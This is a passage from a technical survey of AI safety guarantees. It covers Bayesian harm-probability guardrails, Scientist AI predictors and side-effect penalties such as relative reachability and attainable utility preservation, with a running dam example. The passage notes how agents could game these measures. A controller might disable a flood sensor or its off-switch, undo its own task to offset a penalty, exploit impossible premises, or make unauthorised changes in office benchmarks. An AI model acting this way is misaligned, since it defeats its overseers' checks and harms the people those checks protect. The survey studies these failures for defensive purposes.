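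Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well, and one of whom is right. Averaging their estimates of harm works like a vote, which can give the wrong answer if the member who is right is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate is safe because the right member's estimate cannot exceed it. In practice, however, members are not equally credible, and a large committee will include someone who thinks everything is dangerous. The system therefore weights each theory by its *posterior*, which is proportional to its *prior* (its weight before any data) times the probability it assigned to the observed data.

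In the dam example, let H be a flood in the village. A "dry" theory with a prior of 0.95 puts the chance of heavy rain at 0.1, and a "wet" theory with a prior of 0.05 puts it at 0.5. The average flood risk from holding is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.12, but under the wet theory it is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.15, a guardrail that uses the average allows holding, and one that uses the worst plausible theory blocks it. Both allow either release, since neither release floods the village. The average is the right figure for someone who trusts the priors, but using the worst case also protects the village if the priors are wrong.

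### Independent data

The simpler bound assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The list of theories must be countable, no two theories may be the same distribution, and the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. Under these conditions the posterior of the true theory almost surely tends to 1 as data accumulate. For an action and situation x and data D, the guardrail finds the theory τ with the largest value of

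P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

and uses that theory's probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some finite number of observations, this is at least the true probability of harm. The proof is short. After enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. If another theory still wins the product, it must make up for its lower posterior with a higher probability of harm.

Nobody can tell when that number of observations has been reached. At the start of the dam example, the products are 0.095 for the dry theory and 0.025 for the wet one, so the guardrail uses the dry theory and estimates the risk of holding as 0.1. This is below even the average, and it is a fifth of the real risk if the wet theory is true. One heavy season raises the wet theory's weight to about 0.21 and the estimate to 0.5, but if the controller was holding that season, the village has already flooded.

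### The general case

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes and it changes its actions as it learns. The general bound does not assume independence and allows duplicate theories, but the true theory τ\* must still be on the list with a positive prior. Under these weaker assumptions, the posterior of τ\* may never dominate. However, for any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior.

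This holds because the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises in expectation. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had more than a δ chance of growing by a factor of 1/δ, buying the stock and waiting to sell at that price would make money on average.

This fact immediately gives a weak bound, the largest product of posterior and harm, divided by δ P(τ\*). For holding the water with δ = 0.05, the bound is 2 if the dry theory is true and 38 if the wet theory is true, and neither limits a probability because both exceed 1.

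Discarding implausible theories gives a better bound. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. Its bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it kept. If α < δ P(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ this bound is at least the true probability of harm, for every action and at every time.

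The next table applies all three rules to holding, with α = 0.002. Each heavy season multiplies the odds of the wet theory by 5, and each light season by 5/9.

| Estimated flood risk from holding | At the start | After one heavy season | After six light seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Theory with the largest product | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Worst theory kept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

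If the wet theory is true, the chance that the last rule ever discards it is at most about 4% (0.002 divided by the theory's prior of 0.05). Six light seasons in a row at the start would make the rule discard it, and under the wet theory that happens one time in 64.

To choose α, a developer needs a lower bound on the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true. A richer collection of theories tends to make each prior smaller and requires the guardrail to keep more theories.

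The assumption that the true theory is on the list matters even more. Neither theory can give an estimate above 0.5, so if heavy rain comes in seven seasons out of ten, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.6 would approve holding at a true risk of 0.7. Theories that all omit the same variable can fail in this way too. More data may not produce a stable answer. In an example from the paper's appendix, a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

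### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Their bandit has ten arms, and each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a variance of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates these probabilities after every pull. It favours arms with high expected reward but chooses partly at random.

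Harm is a reward from a single pull that exceeds a threshold, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode lasts for up to 25 pulls. The threshold is roughly the best arm's average reward across random bandits, and an arm whose average reward equals the threshold explodes on half of its pulls. The design imitates cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

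The experiment compared both cautious guardrails with one that used the average over theories and one that cheated by using the true theory. Each ran for 10,000 episodes at several thresholds for acceptable risk. The results were mixed:

- The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths at low thresholds but many at a threshold of 0.1. Small risks add up, since an agent that takes a 0.1 risk on each of 25 pulls dies with probability 0.93.
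- The averaging guardrail had no deaths at low thresholds. At higher ones it died often, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- The general-case guardrail depended heavily on α. With α near 1 it rarely refused anything and the agent often died. With α near 0 it refused almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. In between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
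- The guardrail for independent data was about as conservative as the general one at low α, although its assumptions do not hold in this setting.

The cautious bounds did not clearly outperform a plain average. The test favored averaging, though, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. Averages are well calibrated under that condition, which a real system would seldom meet.

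The guarantee is also hard to use here. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above about 0.001. In a separate test without refusals or deaths, using larger values of α still overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem requires, but this good overall record came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, it usually underestimated the risk.

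### What caution costs

If the dry theory is true, holding gives 0.1 more welfare per season on average than slow release. With α = 0.002 and a threshold of 0.15, the cautious guardrail blocks holding for about ten seasons on average before it first discards the wet theory. The villagers therefore lose about 1 unit of welfare, the same loss that one flood causes relative to a dry season under holding.

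The guardrail may refuse some actions forever. For example, a theory could match the dry theory on everything observed so far but predict that a fast release would undermine the dam. Because the guardrail refuses fast releases, the evidence that would discredit the theory is never collected. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, since some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that harmless actions will cause harm. They suggest that a mentor could supply the missing evidence by demonstrating safe behaviour.

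A guardrail may also refuse every action. In the bandit this ends the episode, but a dam's gates have to be in some position. Under the definition of harm from Beckers and colleagues, with a default utility of 0.9, slow release harms the villagers in light rain. Light rain has probability 0.9 under the dry theory and 0.5 under the wet one. The cautious estimate of harm is 0.9 for either release, from the dry theory, and 0.5 for holding, from the wet theory. Which theory counts as cautious therefore depends on the predicate and on the action. All three estimates exceed a threshold of 0.15, so the guardrail would refuse all three actions.

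### Where H gets its meaning

The bounds hold for any event H to which the theories can assign probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say that developers need not write down a safety condition as long as some process generates data about harm, but they leave building that process to future work. This postpones much of the difficulty of specifying harm.

**A fixed list of bad states.** The developer can decide in advance which states count as harmful. Each theory then gives the chance of reaching one of them:

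P(H = 1 | s, a, τ) = Σ over s′ of P_τ(s′ | s, a) × P_harm(H = 1 | s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. P_harm is 1 for states on the list and 0 for all others. A certificate bounds only the probability of reaching a listed state, given the assumptions about theories.

**Human labels.** People, or sensors they have set up, can record whether harm occurred after each action, and the system can learn from these records. Bengio and colleagues point out that H may mean "harm occurred" in one theory and "someone recorded harm" in another. While the recording works, the two theories make identical predictions. If it ever fails, the data will fit the theory about records better, because the data are records. A certificate may then cover only recorded harm, and a controller could satisfy it by disabling the village's flood sensor.

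The cautious bound gives some protection here. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories for as long as the recording works. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. It may not block a later one, since the right theory can lose most of its weight after the first failure.

A logical formula can use a trained network to evaluate one of its terms, as in Level 4 of the scale by Dalrymple and colleagues. The world model then has to predict the network's input, such as camera images of the village. Suppose the network misses 10% of floods and raises a false alarm in 2% of dry seasons. Holding triggers an alarm with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108, and slow release triggers one with probability 0.02. If the formula allows an alarm probability of at most 0.01, slow release fails solely because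 of false alarms.

The certificate bounds the probability of an alarm. To bound the probability of a flood, the verifier can divide this bound by the share of floods that the network detects, which gives 0.108 / 0.9 = 0.12 for holding. But the 10% miss rate comes from testing on a sample of images, so the proof again depends on the kind of evidence that formal guarantees were meant to improve on. The rate may also be wrong for the unusual situations that a strong planner would seek out.

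The developer can describe the harm in ordinary language, such as "the village comes to harm", and have a model estimate the probability that the sentence is true. The certificate then bounds the probability that the model assigns to the sentence under its own interpretation. If the model is uncertain what the sentence means, it can assign probabilities to several formal interpretations. The Scientist AI proposal develops this option furthest.

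### Scientist AI as a harm filter

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI system that explains and predicts but has no goals. One intended use is to check the actions of other AI systems. The system would list the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is too high. The paper proposes adapting existing language models for this job in the short term. In the long term, it proposes training a new system from scratch, because a model that learned to imitate people might have picked up human-like goals.

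Under the proposal, the guardrail would also reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the premise has probability zero, the ratio is 0/0 and any answer is consistent. An agent could exploit this by asking whether a flood would be harmful given some contradictory assumption.

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, published a more formal version in 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data separate facts from claims. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, contested claims enter the data only as facts about who said what, and the Predictor has to estimate whether they are true. Training never rewards the Predictor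 for the real-world effects of its answers.

The designers choose H, for example that the system has reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. The 2026 paper does not try to settle what H should be, and it acknowledges that a definition that could withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". It also has to assume that the Predictor does not confidently rule out the intended reading of a sentence. It suggests testing this assumption with paraphrases, translations and contradictions, but leaves the tests to later work.

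The guardrail compares the probability of H if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as a rise from 10% to 53%. Bengio and colleagues note that this assumes withholding is the cautious choice. If withholding an instruction leaves the dam's gates shut, withholding still always passes the test, just as inaction did when it was the baseline for counterfactual harm.

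This guardrail is less cautious than the 2025 version in one respect. Suppose "the village comes to harm" probably refers to houses, but has a 5% chance of including the low fields, which slow release always floods. If a 5% reading counts as plausible, the 2025 rule would reject slow release because it is certain to cause harm under that reading. The 2026 guardrail averages over readings, so the fields add only 0.05 to the probability of H.

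The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns the training of the Predictor. A Predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set amount over never answering at all. The theorem groups possible Predictors into bands by how far they are from the correct posterior, as measured by the training loss. It then states that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

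where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof is a few lines of algebra once C exists. The argument that the product is small is informal. To cause a complicated harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate risk on many related questions at once, and few random errors form such a pattern. In the paper's illustration, a mental-health chatbot has to get past the guardrail 100 times with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

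That figure depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. A single shared mistake, such as a belief that gradual influence is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence and that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not establish it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under the stated conditions, which gives a stronger impression than the evidence yet supports.

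The theorem also measures the probability of harm under the posterior, whereas the 2024 bounds concern its probability under the true theory. If the posterior puts the flood risk of holding at 0.12 and the real risk is 0.5, a Predictor that reports 0.12 is honest, and this error alone does not make it count as dangerous. The theorem does not cover such honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. A long series of actions can also be unsafe even if each one passes its check. If a guardrail allows a flood risk of 0.1 every season, the village has a 65% chance of flooding within ten seasons. The 2026 paper therefore adds a separate assumption that total risk stays acceptable over the whole deployment.

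Filters of this kind also face a practical objection. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system, and that if the Scientist AI were equally capable, there would be little reason to use the untrusted system.

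## Limits on side effects

The causal definitions of harm require a welfare value for every outcome, and the guardrails of Bengio and colleagues require someone to specify what counts as harm. Other proposals try to require less information by limiting *side effects*, which are changes that the task does not require, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. An AI system that changes little beyond what its task requires would probably do little harm, whatever people care about. The difficulty is defining side effects without listing everything the system should leave alone.

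### "Don't disturb" and "restore"

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) started from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being and looked for a version that a planning program could check. In one of their examples, a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

They added two kinds of condition to a standard logical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that makes a goal true. For any statement C:

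- *dont-disturb*(C) requires that every instance of C that is true at the start stays true after every step of the plan.
- *restore*(C) requires that every instance of C that is true at the start is true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires it to be false.

The first kind overrides the user's orders, but the user's orders override the second. One could protect the files by setting C to "file f is on tape or file f exists".

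Before adding an action to the plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each condition. Suppose the action is to delete a paper that is not on tape. There are four possible responses to a conflict:

- If the effect was already true at the start, the planner can ignore the conflict.
- If the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, the planner can prevent those circumstances.
- It can make another part of the condition true, here by copying the paper to tape.
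- It can drop the action and look for another way to free up space.

Only the last two work for this paper. The comparison itself takes little computation, since its running time grows with the number of effects times the length of the conditions.

Any set of *dont-disturb* conditions is consistent, because each one forbids only new violations and a plan with no actions creates none. Weld and Etzioni illustrate this with a condition on "P and not P", which they read as forbidding any change to P. Under their definition it forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start. Two separate conditions, one on P and one on not-P, would forbid any change to P.

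Someone still has to write a condition for everything worth protecting. The planner also works only in a very simple world, where it has complete information about the initial state, every action has a predictable result, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Doing nothing in such a world leaves the starting state unchanged. At the dam, it rains whatever the controller does, so the starting state can differ from the state that doing nothing would produce, and anyone defining a measure of side effects has to choose which of the two to compare outcomes against.

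### Low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, dropped the list of protected facts. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u is its success at the task, R is its impact on the world and μ sets how much impact matters. They measure impact against a world in which the AI never came on. To give that world a definite probability, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through.

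Any action moves some atoms, so R has to ignore most differences. One proposal is to describe the world by billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest change in the probability of any combination v of their values:

R = max over v of |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|

The hope is that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of these quantities.

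Oddly, this formula rates the dam's slow release as a bigger impact than the fast release, because it ignores how far apart the reservoir's levels are. Suppose the level is the only quantity and the gates stay shut if the controller never comes on. The level then ends at 2 with probability 0.9 and at 0 with probability 0.1. Slow release always ends at 1, which had probability 0 without the controller, so R = 1. Fast release always ends at 0, so R = 0.9. A worse problem arises with billions of quantities. Any exact combination of values is then extremely improbable with or without the AI, so R could stay near zero even after a large change. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as one option, and adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would avoid this second problem.

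They also doubt that anyone could safely choose μ by trial and error. A developer might start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it step by step, but a single step could take the AI from inactive to dangerous. There may be no safe value in between, because even the news that the AI did something could affect economic policy or the future of AI.

A useful AI sometimes needs to have a large impact. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. One AI, Alice, works out the laser's x-coordinate, and another, Bob, works out the y-coordinate. Each considers only the case in which the other is switched off. In that case Alice's coordinate has little impact, because the laser would miss without Bob's, and the same is true of his. Together they deflect the asteroid. The method fails if Alice can see that Bob is on. The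 example also shows that several AIs could each have a low impact but jointly have a large one, a risk that Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviewed later proposals and still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

### Relative reachability

Later methods keep the subtraction and make R more precise. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into a *baseline* state and a measure d of *deviation* from it. At each step the agent receives

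r(s, a) − β × d(s₁; s₁′)

where r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s₁ is the state that follows, s₁′ is the baseline state at that time and β is a weight. They explain with an omelette why they subtract a penalty instead of forbidding irreversible changes. A ban would stop the agent from breaking eggs, however valuable the omelette. With a suitable β, the agent breaks the eggs but walks around a vase.

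A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Under this *unreachability* measure, every irreversible change gets the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count how many states the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for getting from state x to state y, where N is the number of steps this takes and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ = 1, this is just the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. The *relative reachability* penalty is the average loss over the set S of all states:

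d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ over y in S of max{0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y)}

For the dam, let the states be the three reservoir levels, let γ = 1, and let the baseline be to keep the gates shut. In light rain, the baseline leaves the reservoir at level 2. Since the level can only fall, all three levels are within reach. Slow release leaves it at level 1 and puts one level out of reach, for a penalty of 1/3. Fast release puts two out of reach, for a penalty of 2/3. In heavy rain, the dam breaks under the baseline and the reservoir empties, so no action can leave fewer levels within reach and every penalty is 0. Since light rain has probability 0.9, the expected penalty is 0 for keeping the gates shut, 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 for slow release and 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60 for fast release.

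A bound of 0.4 on the expected penalty rules out fast release and allows the other two options. This improves on the flood predicate, which could not distinguish the two releases. But holding floods the village one season in ten and still gets a perfect score, because the village is not part of the state and the baseline already includes the dam break.

### Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline does not make the bound protect the village. If the baseline is the starting level of 2, the expected penalties are 0.07 for holding, 0.33 for slow release and 0.67 for fast release, so the bound of 0.4 again allows holding and slow release but forbids fast release. If the baseline is slow release, the penalties are 0.03, 0 and 0.33, and the bound allows all three actions.

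Each common baseline also creates its own bad incentive. A starting-state baseline penalises the agent for irreversible changes that would have happened anyway, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. In their example, sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If he eats it, every state that contains the sushi becomes unreachable, so the agent takes it off the belt to avoid the penalty.

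The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in this baseline too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

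*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. Under this baseline, the agent is penalized for the rescue once and gains nothing by undoing it. However, the baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is to simulate doing nothing from both the state after the action and the state after inaction, then compare the two futures.

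*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that that remedy is incomplete, using another example with a vase. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock the vase over. The agent is penalized for this predicted damage when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door behind it. Comparison with inaction from the beginning does give the agent that incentive, so the paper recommends that baseline.

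However, it brings back the incentive to offset. Closing the door undoes a side effect and putting the rescued vase back on the belt undoes the task, but both return the world to what it would have been without the agent. No baseline seems able to distinguish them without some information about what the task was for.

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. But if an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty measured relative to the crash would not count coffee spilled in the car. They suggest "follow the road" as a better default but see no general way to define such defaults.

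### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the one the designer really wants. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward of type i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

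Penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight. Broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one once the designer has corrected its reward. The scale stops the penalty from depending on the units in which someone wrote the auxiliary rewards.

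Unlike relative reachability, the penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off. If it disables the off-switch, it becomes better able to achieve nearly every goal than if it did nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not count this gain.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising all differences, gains as well as losses, can discourage desirable changes. If the relative reachability formula for the dam used absolute differences, slow release would also get a penalty of 1/3 in heavy rain, because it saves the dam and so leaves water in a reservoir that the baseline would have emptied. Its expected penalty would rise from 0.30 to 0.33.

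### Future tasks

The 2020 paper gives a reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. If it breaks the vase now, it cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for the tasks it could still complete:

r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ over i of F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

Task i is to reach a particular goal state, F(i) is the probability of that task, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps it would take to reach the goal from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the next goal.

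This reward encourages interference. If a person is eating, future tasks that involve the food will soon become impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. The paper says there is an *interference incentive* if some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy when the reward for the current task is set to zero. The agent then has a reason to depart from the baseline that has nothing to do with its task.

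To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that starts each future task from the baseline state s′. The real agent gets its reward only when both have reached the goal, so γ^Nᵢ(s) becomes

γ^max{Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)}

The agent can no longer gain from keeping a task possible if the task would have been impossible by default. In a deterministic environment, this provably removes the interference incentive, and the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The dam example gives the same result if we fix the weather and then average. With γ = 1 and β = 1, holding earns 0.93 at the end of the season, slow release 0.63 and fast release 0.33, so the gaps from holding are again 0.30 and 0.60.

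If the designer knows which tasks are likely, a planner can directly account for the effort they will take. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that has to clear a block out of its way. An ordinary planner puts the block in the blue region, where a different block has to go in the next task. The anticipatory planner uses slightly more effort at first to put the block where it won't be in the way of later tasks.

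### Tests in small grid worlds

The early experiments used worlds with a few dozen squares. In the 2018 paper, an agent trained for 10,000 episodes in each world with every combination of baseline and deviation measure, and the results were averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant ideal behaviour and 0 meant the bad behaviour the world was built to reveal.

- In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline.
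- In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline because the agent put the vase back. Every measure did well with the stepwise baseline.
- In a third world, the agent could reach its goal faster by pushing a box irretrievably into a corner. It did so without a penalty and also with the unreachability penalty, for a score of 0. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

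So in two of the three worlds, the agent behaved well without a penalty, and a badly designed penalty made its behavior worse. Tuning also helped produce the successes. For each penalty and world, the experimenters tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on the true objective, which the agent never saw. A designer who could score side effects this way would need a general penalty less.

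Turner and colleagues tested an agent in five situations. In each, it had to reach its goal without causing a particular side effect: wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
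|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, no simulation of later steps | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
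| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The failures mostly result from the choice of baseline and whether the measure counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains too. They found that five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effects, which supports their idea that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve others. But the test worlds were tiny, and almost every goal in them depended on moving around freely, so the correlation may be weaker elsewhere.

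The penalty's weight, λ, also mattered. Reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of future reward, so the penalty equalled the scale and the agent's net reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the net reward was negative and the agent never finished its task.

### How the world is divided into states

Relative reachability averages over states, so its result depends on the chosen description of the world. In the next table, the dam, the weather and the baseline stay the same, and only the gauge that records the water level changes.

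| Gauge readings | Hold | Slow release | Fast release | Refused at a bound of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | fast |
| "full" or "not full" | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | slow and fast |
| "empty" or "not empty" | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | fast |
| eleven steps from 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.82 | slow and fast |

With the finest gauge, slow release makes five of the eleven readings unreachable, and 0.9 × 5/11 is just above the bound. A more precise instrument therefore leaves the controller with only one permitted action, the one that can flood the village. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. This would help, but it gives up much of the original aim, which was to limit side effects without first finding out what people value.

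AUP depends less directly on the list of states, but its auxiliary rewards are functions of those states. If the state does not include the village, no auxiliary reward can depend on it.

Another approach is to ask a supervisor what the agent may change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe the world by separate features, some of which the agent may already change. As Krakovna and colleagues summarise it, the method chooses which other features to ask about using minimax regret, which in general means minimising the largest possible shortfall from the best choice. At the dam, the features could be the reservoir, the fields and the village. If the supervisor allows changes to the first two but not the third, the controller can release water, and a 1% limit on the chance of changing the village rules out holding the water back. Unlike reachability, this protects the village, but only because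 someone made it a feature. Forbidding any influence on a feature would be stricter, and is the idea behind non-interference.

### Language-model agents

Recent tests of side effects use agents that send emails, edit files and update calendars. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABENCH, a set of 201 simulated office tasks with a deterministic check for changes the user did not authorise. Across 11 frontier models, such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs where the agent achieved the requested goal. A benchmark that recorded only success would have missed the latter. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but the rate was still 8.4% on traps with no ambiguity.

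SABENCH measures how often damage occurs, not whether a penalty would prevent it. Unlike in the reachability methods, its standard is whether the user authorised a change, so a trivial, easily reversed edit can count as a violation and an irreversible one can be acceptable. This is closer to the written conditions of Weld and Etzioni, and it suits office work, where sending an email is irreversible and often the purpose of the task.

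Simulated tools may hide some of the damage. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audited the environments behind such tests and confirmed defects in four published benchmarks. It also cites a complaint that simulated tools commonly leave out downstream side effects. A test cannot count damage that its simulator never produces, and a verifier that used the same simulator as its world model would miss it too.

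The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to software, lets a tool's provider label it "read-only" or "destructive". But *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the specification treats these labels as advisory, so a certificate that relied on them would be only as reliable as the provider's labelling. The paper also mentions a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse, which is the kind of ban whose problems the omelette example illustrated.

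### From a penalty to a bound

An agent that trades deviation against reward will accept any amount of deviation if the reward is large enough. Fast release at the dam has an expected penalty 0.30 higher than slow release, so a controller with weight β will choose fast release whenever the extra reward exceeds 0.30β. A downstream farmer's strong demand for water could raise the reward that much.

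A developer can turn the penalty into a specification by taking it out of the reward and requiring that its expected value under the world model be at most some number c. She has to choose c, the baseline and the list of states in advance. Relative reachability always lies between 0 and 1, so one minus its expected value already has the form that Dalrymple and colleagues require of a specification. For example, c = 0.4 gives a permissible range of 0.6 to 1. The AUP ratio can exceed 1 when an action greatly increases what the agent can achieve, so it would need a cap first.

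Like the flood predicate, a bound on the average penalty allows gambling. A controller that releases slowly in two seasons out of three and fast in the third has an expected penalty of exactly 0.4, so it passes. The developer could instead limit the probability that the penalty exceeds 0.5. Fast release has a 0.9 probability of exceeding 0.5, so a limit of 0.01 would allow fast release in only about one season in ninety.

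The bound also has to cover the whole sequence of events. Suppose the controller could act twice in a season of light rain, lowering the water by one level each time. With the stepwise baseline, each action has a penalty of 1/3 and stays within a limit of 0.4, but together they empty the reservoir. Comparing the final state with the result of inaction from the beginning gives a penalty of 2/3, which exceeds the limit. With a strict enough limit, though, that comparison would also require an agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

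In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight on an AUP-style penalty after each observed violation. This keeps the long-run violation rate near a chosen target, but they say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

Checking a fixed bound can take a lot of computation. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider infeasible beyond grid worlds, and their experiments also used a perfect simulator to predict the results of inaction. A verifier can avoid some of this by overestimating the loss. It can assume that every state was reachable under the baseline, and count a state as still reachable only if someone has supplied a plan for reaching it. For the dam, this gives losses of 0.07, 0.33 and 0.67, with the same verdicts as before. In a world where much changes without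 the agent, however, the verifier would attribute all of those changes to the agent, and could reject every action, including doing nothing.

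## Non-interference and protected boundaries

Measures of side effects add up changes across the whole state of the world, which is why the verdict on the dam depended on the gauge. *Non-interference* requires only that one party's actions make no difference to one named part of a system. The idea comes from computer security, where it can guarantee, for instance, that nothing a secret program does affects what an ordinary user sees on screen. Some AI safety researchers want a similar guarantee for people.

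### Deleting one party's commands

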